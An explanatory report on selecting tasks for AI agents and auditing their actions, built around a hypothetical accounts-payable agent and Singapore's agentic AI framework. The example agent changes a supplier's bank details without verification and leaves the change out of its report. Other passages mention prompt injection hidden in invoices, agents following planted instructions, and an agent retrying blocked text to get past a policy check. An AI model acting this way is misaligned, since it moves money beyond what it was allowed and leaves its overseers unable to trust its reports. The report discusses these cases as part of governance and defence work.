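# Selecting tasks for AI agents and auditing their actions in organisations

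## What it means to give a task to an agent and to audit it

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through software tools. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, even if another organisation built it. The deployer must decide which tasks the agent may do alone, which need a person's approval and which only people may do. This is called task selection. The deployer must also be able to show afterwards what the agent did, under which rule and on whose authority, so it needs a record that someone else can check.

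Delegation and auditing depend on each other. A deployer can give an agent more work if people find its mistakes in time to correct them. If the steps of a task leave no usable record, a good success rate in testing is a weak reason to delegate it, because nobody will notice if the rate later drops.

Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading laboratories. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A payroll script that runs unattended every month would arguably meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's. The stricter definition is more useful to a deployer because it separates agents, whose steps emerge only as they work,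 from scripts, whose steps anyone can read in advance. Users can also be unsure of an agent's boundaries. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

A chatbot answers a question and stops, and a person decides what to do with the answer. In a fixed automated workflow, a programmer specifies every step and branch beforehand. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. Most company systems combine fixed rules with some freedom of choice, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for deployers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

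### An accounts-payable agent at work

Suppose a manufacturer has given an agent the work of accounts payable, the part of its finance department that pays suppliers. The agent has four tools. It can read the invoice inbox, look up purchase orders and delivery records, send payments through the company's bank, and edit the supplier register, which holds each supplier's bank details. A clerk tells the agent to pay the invoices that fall due this week.

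The agent drafts a plan to list the invoices, match each one to an order and a delivery, pay those that match and report the rest. It then starts making tool calls, which are individual requests to a tool, such as a database query or a payment. A call to the inbox returns three invoices.

One invoice, for €2,400, matches its order and delivery record, so the agent pays it. Another is for €5,150 against an order for €5,000, a case the plan did not cover. The agent searches the finance policy, finds that differences above 2 per cent need approval, and sends the clerk a question. The last invoice, for €18,000, matches its order exactly but has a new bank account number and a request that customers update their records. The agent edits the register, pays the invoice and reports that it has paid two invoices and that one is awaiting approval. The report is accurate but doesn't mention the changed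 account.

A supplier that has changed banks and a fraudster posing as that supplier would send much the same invoice. A chatbot could have compared the documents, but the clerk would still have had to make the payment. A fixed workflow would have stopped at the new account number unless a programmer had written a branch for it. The freedom that let the agent handle the price difference sensibly also let it send €18,000 to an account that nobody had verified. The invoice might also have contained a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent has to process.

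Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and a change to any of these might have prevented the payment. Different training might have made the model more likely to pause. The harness, which consists of the instructions and guardrails around the model, could have required confirmation before any change of bank details. Without the editing tool, the agent could not have changed the register. The environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can reach, could have held only a copy of the register. A manufacturer that buys its model from a laboratory has little control over the training, but it can usually set or negotiate the other three parts.

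### Action space and autonomy

Some of those remedies limit what the agent can do, and others limit what it can decide. IMDA treats these as separate properties. An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far the agent, rather than a person or a fixed procedure, decides what to do next. IMDA counts both among the factors that determine risk, along with reversibility.

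A deployer can change an agent's action space and its autonomy independently. If the manufacturer removes the payment and editing tools and lets the agent match invoices all night with nobody watching, the agent has a small action space and high autonomy. If the manufacturer instead keeps all four tools but makes the agent ask before every call, the agent has a wide action space and low autonomy. Removing a tool prevents the agent from taking an action through that route, whatever an attacker writes on an invoice. An approval step leaves the action possible, so blocking a harmful one depends on the approver's attention.

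To map an action space, IMDA looks at which systems the agent can reach (a sealed test environment, the organisation's own systems or outside services) and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. A deployer should also look at permissions in combination. Editing the supplier register, for example, is an internal action that moves no money, but it determines where the next external payment goes. Mapping is much harder for computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Their tool list may have a single entry, and the action space is then roughly whatever the logged-in account can do.

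*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the same separation into a permission scheme, in which an agent may have permission to take part in an action while a separate level limits how independently it can proceed. At level A2, the agent needs human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation before any action with real consequences. At A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it may also pass limited authority to other agents.

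### Five levels defined by the user's role

The best-known scale of agent autonomy comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user.

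| Level and user's role | Who plans, and how the user can intervene | The accounts-payable agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The clerk works through the invoices and asks the agent to find matching orders |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time | The agent matches invoices while the clerk handles disputes and payments |
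| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can comment, pause it or request changes | The agent drafts the payment run, asks which suppliers come first and revises |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and sign-off on consequential actions | The agent pays routine invoices and asks before large payments or changed bank details |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its activity logs or switch it off | The agent pays everything and edits the register; the clerk reads the log |

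Feng and colleagues show that autonomy is a design choice by keeping the model, tools, environment and request fixed and varying only the level of autonomy. In their example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries. At level 5, the agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis. These are sketches of possible behaviour, not experiments, but they illustrate how designers can choose to run a highly capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

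On the Thursday run, the accounts-payable agent worked at level 4, but the list of actions that needed sign-off covered price differences and wrongly left out bank details. Feng and colleagues treat deciding which actions need sign-off as an open problem, since an agent may not reliably recognise which ones are consequential. They also warn that users who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Level 5 removes both the requests and the safeguard they provide. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay nonetheless allows it in two cases, neither of which covers paying suppliers: work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, and closed environments from which no effect can reach the outside world.

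The user on this scale is whoever makes the request, which can be another AI agent. A supervising agent could therefore be the approver, so the manufacturer could not conclude from a level 4 label that a person had approved anything. The definition also leaves out how much the instructions restrict the agent. An agent that follows a detailed written procedure with nobody watching would rank high on the scale. IMDA, which uses four levels adapted from the essay, instead counts such instructions as a limit on autonomy. IMDA's broader definition is safer for a deployer, because a procedure can restrict an agent even when no person is present.

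Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it is rated level 5. Otherwise a helper joins in, at first only approving or rejecting, then giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The procedure finds the least help the agent needs to do the work. That depends heavily on competence, so the result is better read as an upper limit than as the level at which a deployer should run the agent.

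### Earlier work on dividing tasks between people and machines

Engineers and psychologists considered which tasks to give machines long before language models existed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. Taken literally, the list recommends automating whatever machines do better. Fitts and his colleagues were more cautious than many of their readers and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Critics have since objected that the list treats the division of work as fixed and ignores the organisation around it.

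Later researchers replaced the choice between person and machine with degrees of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five Knight levels, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea vehicles remotely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then split the job into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision) and let each have its own level of automation. This is more useful to the manufacturer than a single label for the whole agent. The manufacturer could automate the reading and matching of invoices almost fully, let the agent decide on routine payments, and leave every change of bank details to a person.

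Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A clerk who used to match invoices now checks an agent's matches, which may require different skills.

### Records, audits and accountability

Three weeks after the Thursday run, the supplier telephones to ask why its €18,000 has not arrived. The manufacturer now needs several things that are easy to confuse. Quality is whether the agent's work was right, and here one payment was wrong. Traceability is the ability to link that payment back to the invoice, the edit to the register, the permission that allowed the edit and the clerk's instruction. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define the remaining terms:

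- **Auditability** is a property of the system: it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check its actions.
- **Auditing** is the work of reconstructing what happened from that evidence, comparing it with the rules and assigning responsibility.
- **Accountability** is the goal: an auditor can determine whether the system kept the rules and who or what was responsible for a breach.

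The quality of an agent's work is separate from its auditability. An agent might pay a thousand invoices correctly and leave no evidence that it did so, while another might misdirect a payment and leave a complete record of the error. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows partly from their definitions, which base accountability on what an auditor can determine. A court might still hold the manufacturer liable for a payment that nobody can reconstruct. But without evidence, the company cannot show that it followed its own rules or find out which of them failed.

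An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions and decisions, kept so that someone else can check them later, possibly someone who distrusts the people who ran the system. Most software already keeps logs, but these may not be enough for an audit. Developers write debugging logs for themselves, to find out why a program failed, so they record what helps with that and may overwrite or delete the rest.

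Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. An ordinary log shows both actions but not what happened between them: the agent tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent tried again with altered text, and a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the lookup and the email cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or got round it. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for a record that would settle such questions, including recoverable actions and protection against silent alteration. For the misdirected €18,000, a log entry that reads "payment sent" is accurate but nearly useless, because the auditor needs the old and new account numbers, the message that prompted the change and the rule, if there was one, that let the agent make it without asking.

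Accountants have long worked this way, tracing a figure in the books back to the invoice or receipt behind it. They also separate duties, so that the employee who maintains supplier records is not the one who releases payments. The manufacturer broke this rule when it gave one agent both tools. Computer security adopted the audit trail for similar reasons. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, required all but the lowest grades of system to record which user took each security-relevant action and to protect those records from alteration.

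An auditor can learn less from the name on an entry when an agent made the change than when a person did. The register shows that the agent's account changed the supplier's bank details, but the clerk who gave the instruction did not choose that step, and whoever granted the editing permission may not have known of the supplier. If the agent had passed the job to a second agent, the entry might carry only the second agent's name. The audit trail therefore has to preserve the whole delegation chain, from the person who gave the instruction, through each agent in between, to the tool used to make the change.

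## Scoring tasks by risk: Singapore's framework and the firms that apply it

The manufacturer could have prevented the misdirected payment when it chose which duties to give the agent. IMDA's framework offers guidance on that choice. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched it in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) invited companies to comment and submit their own cases. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

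The framework is voluntary, although that may change for some uses. In October 2026, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reported that the government was considering tighter rules. Existing guidelines apply to agents in the meantime, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026).

### Ten factors and no formula

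IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood. A deployer first weighs the risk of a use case against its benefits. IMDA lists five factors for impact and five for likelihood, but says there are others. The last column below applies these ten factors to the accounts-payable agent.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
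| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use case | Little tolerance of error; many or critical processes depend on the agent | Money leaves the company, so tolerance is low |
| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with a memory that lasts between sessions | It reads suppliers' bank details |
| External systems | The agent can leak data to outside services or disrupt them | It sends instructions to the bank |
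| Scope of actions | Permission to write as well as read; a wide range of tools | It has only four tools, but two of them change things |
| Reversibility | Changes that are hard to undo, such as those that create a contract | An edit is easy to undo and a payment is not |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its steps instead of following a set procedure | It plans its own payment run |
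| Task complexity | Many steps, or much analysis at each step | Matching is simple; price differences are less so |
| External systems | Untrusted material can reach the agent | Anyone can email an invoice to the inbox |
| Outside provider | The deployer has a limited view of the agent, or limited control over it | The manufacturer buys the model but sets the tools |
| System complexity | Several agents interact, decide together or hand over work | One agent works alone |

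External systems appear twice because an agent with outside access can both send confidential data out and take in a prompt injection. One of the framework's case studies covers Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that runs 26 internal agents with wide access to its information. When the company built its first agent for outsiders, it had employees vet each incoming message before the agent received it.

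IMDA doesn't assign weights or points to the factors. It illustrates each with a pair of examples, such as an agent that reschedules meetings and one that emails people outside the organisation. The deployer must then place its own task somewhere between them. IMDA also gives no rule for comparing a rare, severe error with a frequent, minor one.

IMDA advises that deterministic (fixed) workflows may suit some use cases better than agents. Paying an invoice that exactly matches its order and delivery record is a good candidate. A script can compare the three documents and release the money, and instructions hidden in an invoice cannot change what it does. An agent is more useful for reading untidy documents and investigating mismatches.

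If an agent suits the work, the deployer restricts its tools, permissions and autonomy, then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after those controls. If the manufacturer's bank rejects any payment above €3,000 from the agent, no single payment can lose more than that, however badly the agent reasons. The bank would also need to enforce a daily limit, since an agent can make many small payments in an hour. A task that was too risky without these limits may be acceptable with them.

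Some risk always remains, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much it can tolerate. It suggests that senior leaders, such as board members and department heads, define which uses are permitted. The framework sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies could apply it conscientiously to the same agent and reach opposite decisions.

### Dayos: three questions about every type of ticket

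The framework's fullest example of task selection comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software that automates work in business systems such as Oracle and Workday. Dayos replaced ServiceNow, its IT ticketing system, with an agent built on its product, Hero. The change took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year. The agent reads every internal IT request, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

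Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. The scores placed each type in one of three tiers, which determine how much the agent may do.

Tier 1 covers 60 per cent of tickets. These are password resets, access requests and status enquiries, which Dayos rates as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts its proposal until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly.

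Tier 2 holds 30 per cent of tasks, those with moderate severity and partial reversibility. They include updating the chart of accounts (the categories under which a company records its transactions), correcting how data passes between systems, and diagnosing failed connections. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries anything out.

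The remaining 10 per cent, tier 3, consists of software releases into live use and changes to security or permissions. The agent takes no part in these. Dayos says it will reconsider particular actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection are proven in practice.

The scheme concentrates engineers' attention on the 40 per cent of tickets where a mistake would do the most harm. Its weak point is tier 1, where Dayos argues that errors cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. Reversing an action does not always undo its consequences. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again in seconds, but the impostor may already have read the files that the account gave access to. The delay before anyone reviews the agent's actions also matters, and "biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. The case study gives neither the sample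 size nor the number of errors the reviewer found.

The employee's confirmation catches only some errors. Someone whose password still doesn't work will object, but someone who asked for access to one folder and received access to ten has no reason to complain and may not notice. Dayos also puts access requests in tier 1 and permission changes in tier 3, although granting access usually means changing a permission. It may have a sensible dividing line, such as a list of standard permissions that any employee may have, but it has not published one. And because the agent classifies the tickets, it could misread a request and treat a tier 3 change as tier 1. The reviewer can look for this in the reasoning chain, which records how the agent classified the ticket, although IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

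Even the share of work that the agent completes alone is uncertain. Dayos (2026) repeated the 60, 30 and 10 per cent split in a press release, but a later company statement in Vietnam Investment Review's *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement* reported "60% of Tier 1 tickets now resolved autonomously". If tier 1 holds 60 per cent of tickets and the agent resolves 60 per cent of those, the automation rate (the share of tasks an AI system completes without human review) would be 36 per cent, rather than the 60 per cent that the framework's account implies.

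### OCBC and MSD: limiting the role and grading the agent

According to the framework's case study, OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives agents narrow tasks and leaves every decision to people. Its private banking arm, Bank of Singapore, must establish how each wealthy client acquired their wealth as part of its anti-money-laundering controls. The bank's agents extract figures from tax submissions, property documents and company reports, draft a memo on the client's source of wealth and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents.

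This task would score high for severity on Dayos's questions, because a bank that accepts laundered money may face serious consequences. But a draft has no outside effect until someone relies on it, so the bank can easily correct a mistake if a reviewer finds it first. Bank of Singapore (2025) says the tool cut the time to write a report from ten days to one hour, for work that used to involve reading hundreds of pages. Relationship managers refine the draft before internal review teams assess it. A manager who finishes in an hour has probably not reread all the documents, and would find it easier to spot a clumsy sentence than a missing source of income. The tool does compare clients' claims with benchmarks for salaries and company revenue, which should expose some implausible figures.

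OCBC's publicity says the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks" (OCBC, 2026), but the framework's case study rules out self-initiated action. Both could be true if a manager starts the process by uploading documents and the agent then chooses the order of its subtasks. The difference matters for task selection because an agent that can start work on its own needs limits on when it runs as well as on what it does.

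MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades agents instead of individual tasks. It has five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle undergo an established AI impact assessment, and those higher up go to enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place, because it does not consider monitoring sufficient for them.

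By default, MSD also confines agents built into other companies' software to that software. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly within its own product but not in combination with other vendors' products.

Grading whole agents is practical for a company that cannot examine every task 75,000 people might delegate, but it is coarse. The accounts-payable agent would receive a single level, although answering a supplier's question and changing a bank account carry very different risks. The manufacturer could avoid this by splitting the work between two agents with separate permissions, so that each level applies to a narrower set of duties.

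### Scoring how easily people notice an error

None of IMDA's ten factors measures how easily someone would notice an agent's mistake. Dayos comes close when it asks whether a person can realistically review each step, but the reviewer may still miss the error. For example, someone can read a proposed change of bank details in five seconds without being able to tell from the screen whether it is genuine.

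Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, a guide for office workers who use the company's AI assistant, includes this as one of four criteria:

- **Repeatability:** whether the task follows the same pattern each time.
- **Impact:** what happens if the output is wrong.
- **Error detectability:** how easy it is to spot and correct a mistake.
- **Time sensitivity:** how much speed matters.

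The worker breaks a job into subtasks and decides whether to automate each one with human review, have a person lead it with AI support, or leave it entirely to people. A weekly status report suits automation with review because it follows a pattern and the worker can compare its figures with the source. Approving a budget stays with people. Microsoft warns that some errors, such as incorrect spreadsheet formulas, may be hard to see, and advises having a person check the output or do the task manually in such cases. It also treats urgency as a reason to automate, unless the deadline is so short that nobody would have time to review the output, in which case the task may be better left to a person.

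Microsoft's guide has no separate criterion for reversibility, which matters more for payments than for drafts. It assumes that people will review most outputs before use, so it offers little help in choosing tasks that an agent may complete without review. It also suggests asking Copilot whether a task is suitable for automation. The answer may help a worker think, but it should not settle the question, because a model that gets a task wrong may also be wrong about whether it can do the task.

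*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), gives checking a larger role. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, including criticality, reversibility and verifiability (the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome). Under what the paper calls contract-first decomposition, a system delegates a task only if its result can be verified precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated software test.

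OCBC's division of labour follows part of this logic. A reviewer can compare a salary figure in the memo with the tax notice it came from. The plausibility of a client's whole fortune is a matter of judgement, and splitting it into smaller questions does not make it checkable. A deployer that applied the rule strictly would have to leave that judgement to people, as the bank does. Tomašev and colleagues propose a design rather than test a working system, and they acknowledge that verification can fail when people disagree about subjective work or when errors come to light long after everyone has marked the task complete.

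A small calculation shows why detection deserves its own score. Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes an error, *d* the probability that someone notices it while it can still be undone, *c* the cost of a timely correction and *L* the loss if nobody notices in time. The expected loss each time the agent performs the task is:

*p* × [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Reversibility reduces the loss from an error only if someone notices the error. Suppose two tasks each have an error rate of 1 per cent, a correction cost of €10 and a loss of €1,000 if an error is missed. A scheme that considers only severity and reversibility would put them in the same tier. If people catch 95 per cent of the errors in one task, its expected loss is about €0.60 each time it is done. If they catch only 20 per cent in the other, its expected loss is about €8, more than thirteen times as much. These numbers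 are invented, but missing more errors raises the expected loss of any task for which correcting an error costs less than discovering it too late.

Errors that are hard to detect also distort the deployer's estimate of *p*. If people notice only a fifth of an agent's errors, its observed error rate is a fifth of the true rate, and the deployer may give it more freedom as a result. Engineers deal with a similar problem in failure mode and effects analysis, which rates each possible fault by its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect.

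### Three duties of the accounts-payable agent

The manufacturer can now score its agent's duties separately. The illustrative ratings below are for an agent with the four tools described earlier.

| Duty | Severity and reversibility | Can a person review each case? | Would someone notice an error in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a supplier when the company will pay its invoice | Low; a second email can correct the first | Yes, but review takes about as long as replying | Usually, because the supplier expects the money on that date | Agent alone, replying only to the address on file |
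| Pay a €2,400 invoice that matches its order and delivery record | Moderate; recovery depends on the supplier or the bank | Yes, at much of the cost of doing the work by hand | A supplier will report an underpayment but may not report a duplicate | Automatic below a ceiling, with a fixed rule against duplicates and later review of a sample |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High, through every later payment; the edit itself takes seconds to undo | Yes, because changes are rare | Probably not until the supplier asks for its money | A person, after calling a number already on file |

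IMDA gives emails to outside parties as an example of actions that are hard to reverse, and it lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. A manufacturer that took the list literally would have the clerk approve every payment and every reply, including a seemingly trivial answer to the query. Elsewhere, IMDA describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The decision in the table follows that more flexible reading. It limits replies to registered addresses because a fraudster could use a payment date and would not report receiving it by mistake.

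The matching rule does much of the checking for the small invoice. The order and the delivery record come from the manufacturer's own staff, so an attacker would have to corrupt at least two sources to get a false invoice through. If an agent makes the payment instead of a script, the payment software should enforce the ceiling and the duplicate check so that the agent's reasoning cannot override them.

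The risk score for a change to a supplier's bank details depends on what is being scored. Someone who scores only the database edit would find it easy to undo and review, and might place it in the equivalent of Dayos's tier 1, while someone who considers the payments that follow would rate it severe and barely reversible. Scoring detectability as well makes the safer answer easier to reach, because a fraudulent change looks the same as a genuine one in the register. In the example, three weeks passed before the supplier telephoned.

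The manufacturer can also improve detectability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a dispute period before a task becomes final. The manufacturer could adapt this by notifying the supplier at its old contact address whenever bank details change and holding the first payment to the new account for several days. The call would remain the main check, but the delay would give the genuine supplier a chance to object if the clerk skipped the call or dialled a number from the fraudulent invoice.

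### Limits of scoring

Every score in the table is a judgement, and another finance manager might rate the small payment "low" or the query "moderate". IMDA recommends threat modelling, which partly addresses this. A team sets out step by step how an attacker might compromise the system, so that scores are based on specific events rather than a general sense of danger. A simpler precaution would be to have two people score each duty separately and discuss the differences.

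Test results can replace some of the guesswork about likelihood. In October 2026 IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents, covering the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The kit has four steps, beginning with identifying risks and designing tests (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). Singapore also introduced an accreditation scheme for outside testing firms. The manufacturer can use a test to measure how often its agent misreads an invoice, but it still has to decide how large a loss it should be willing to bear.

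Dayos, OCBC and MSD describe their categories but not the scores that separate them, so another company cannot repeat their classifications. IMDA comes nearest to a fixed exclusion when it advises organisations to avoid deploying OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, as it stands in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. Companies have a fair reason to keep some thresholds private, since a fraudster who knew of the €3,000 ceiling could send an invoice for €2,900, but this does not justify leaving them out of internal records. If the manufacturer does not record each score, the reason for it and who approved it, an auditor can check whether the agent followed the rules for its tier but not whether the task belonged in that tier.

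The evidence that scoring works in practice comes largely from the firms that use it. IMDA invites organisations to submit their experiences as examples of responsible deployment, so a company with a failed project has little reason to apply. Some contributors also sell the products they describe, including Dayos, whose press release about its case study offered Hero from $60,000 a year and called the framework a procurement checklist for buyers. The cases are good evidence that companies can organise work in this way, but they do little to show that it reduces errors, because Dayos, OCBC and MSD publish no error rates from before and after the change.

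In one case in the framework, Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested computer-use agents. When the task was to help citizens apply for social assistance, the agents entered personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases. Their recorded reasoning showed that they sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed they had to include everything they had received. In another test, a chatbot's replies contained planted malicious instructions, and the agents sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. Results like these are more useful for scoring a task than a saving in licence fees.

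A more basic problem is that scoring each task separately can miss harm that comes from a sequence of tasks. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier asks the accounts-payable agent when the next payment is due, and the agent answers. The fraudster then requests a change to the supplier's bank details, choosing a time when the clerk is busy with the weekly run. The agent later pays a genuine invoice, correctly matched to its order, into the new account. Only the change of details looks risky in isolation. If the clerk lets it through, nobody checks again, because the query and the payment both have low risk scores.

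Tomašev and colleagues describe the same weakness in chains of agents. An attacker can divide a harmful objective into harmless-looking subtasks, and the intent may become visible only when someone combines the results. Their remedy for poor verifiability is to split tasks into smaller ones, which could make this worse because checking each piece does not test the combination. Accidents can follow the same pattern. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure in a supply chain, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small later in the process.

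In its framework, IMDA advises deployers to test entire workflows as well as final outputs, to keep monitoring after launch and to review the risks again when a model, a tool or the business context changes. It also recommends taint tracing, or mapping how untrusted data moves through a system. For the manufacturer, the map would start at the invoice inbox, which anyone can email, pass through the supplier register and end at the bank. That path should have its own score, based on the worst outcome it could lead to. The manufacturer could then block the path by removing the agent's permission to edit the register, while still letting it answer queries and pay matched invoices.

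## Setting the limit by measured quality: a statistical rule for releasing work without review

Dayos, OCBC and MSD sorted work into categories by judgement. An organisation can instead decide how many errors it will tolerate and test whether an AI system stays within that limit. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) sets out a method for doing this with recurring tasks whose results an expert can mark as right or wrong.

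One such task at the manufacturer is assigning every invoice to an account in the company's books, such as freight or machine maintenance. An accountant can tell whether the agent has chosen the right account, and can move a misplaced invoice until the books close for the month.

### How a release rule works

The method applies to generate–verify workflows. A generator, usually a language model, proposes an answer. A verifier, often a second model, gives the answer a score between 0 and 1 and comments on it. If the score is too low, the generator revises the answer and resubmits it.

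A release rule consists of a score threshold and a maximum number of attempts. The first answer to reach the threshold goes out without review. If no answer reaches it within that limit, the task goes to an expert. The company doesn't need to retrain either model or know how the verifier scores answers.

Four quantities describe a rule and the standard it has to meet:

- **Automation rate:** the share of tasks for which the rule releases an answer without review.
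- **Released-error rate:** the share of those released answers that an expert would reject.
- **Tolerance (α):** the highest released-error rate the organisation will accept.
- **Failure probability (δ):** the highest acceptable chance of choosing a rule that exceeds the tolerance.

If a rule releases answers for 400 of 1,000 invoices and 12 of those answers are wrong, its automation rate is 40 per cent and its released-error rate is 3 per cent. The released-error rate excludes the 600 invoices that went to an accountant, so releasing fewer answers does not by itself lower it. The company wants the rule with the highest automation rate among those whose released-error rate is at most α.

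### Why a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Raising the threshold never increases the automation rate, and allowing more attempts never reduces it. The released-error rate has no such fixed direction, because changing the threshold can also change which answer the workflow releases.

Cho and Sun prove this with three tasks and three rounds. In their example, the first and third answers to every task are right and the second is wrong. The verifier gives these scores:

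| Round | Quality of the answer | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.25, task 1 stops at its first answer, task 2 at its second and task 3 at its third, and one of the three released answers is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the first answer to task 1 no longer passes, so the workflow releases the second, which is wrong, bringing the errors to two out of three. With a threshold of 0.75, every task reaches its third answer and there are no errors. The automation rate is 100 per cent in all three cases.

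Allowing more attempts can also raise or lower the released-error rate. At the lowest threshold, it is zero with one attempt, one half with two and one third with three. Each extra attempt gives the generator a chance to correct a mistake, but also gives a wrong answer another chance to get a high score. In an earlier paper, *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) compare the second effect with p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps checking noisy data until a result looks significant. If a wrong answer has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is about 40 per cent.

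### The pilot

The company therefore needs experts to judge a sample of answers before it can trust any threshold. It first fixes a set of thresholds, the maximum number of rounds, α, δ and the number of expert reviews it will pay for. Then it runs a pilot:

1. For each new task, the company picks one of the thresholds at random.
2. The workflow runs until an answer reaches that threshold or the rounds run out.
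3. If an answer passes, an expert marks it right or wrong. If none passes, the company records that too, because it needs the figure to estimate the automation rate.
4. The pilot ends when the experts have completed the planned number of reviews.

Experts review only the answers that a rule would release, whereas a general accuracy test would also include answers that the verifier had rejected.

Some reviews count towards several rules. If an answer passes a threshold of 0.9 in the third round, every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least three attempts would have released the same answer, so one review counts for all of them. It may not count for a rule with a threshold of 0.95, because the workflow might have continued and released a different answer.

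### Testing one rule

Let *R* be the number of reviewed answers that a particular rule would have released, and *B* the number of those that the expert marked wrong. The company assumes that the rule is unsafe until the evidence makes this implausible. It calculates the probability of finding *B* or fewer errors if the true released-error rate were exactly α:

*p* = P(Bin(*R*, α) ≤ *B*)

Here Bin(*R*, α) is the number of errors in *R* independent answers, each with probability α of being wrong. If this p-value is at most δ, the company can approve the rule.

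With α and δ both at 5 per cent, a rule tested alone needs 59 reviewed answers with no errors. If one answer in twenty were wrong, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. With 58 answers, the chance would be 5.1 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit. If the expert finds one error, the rule needs 93 reviewed answers in total.

Factories have long used tests of this kind to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts. An inspector checks a random sample and accepts the delivery if the number of defects is low enough. *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that defects may remain even when the sample contains none. Similarly, 59 clean answers are evidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, but they do not show that it is zero.

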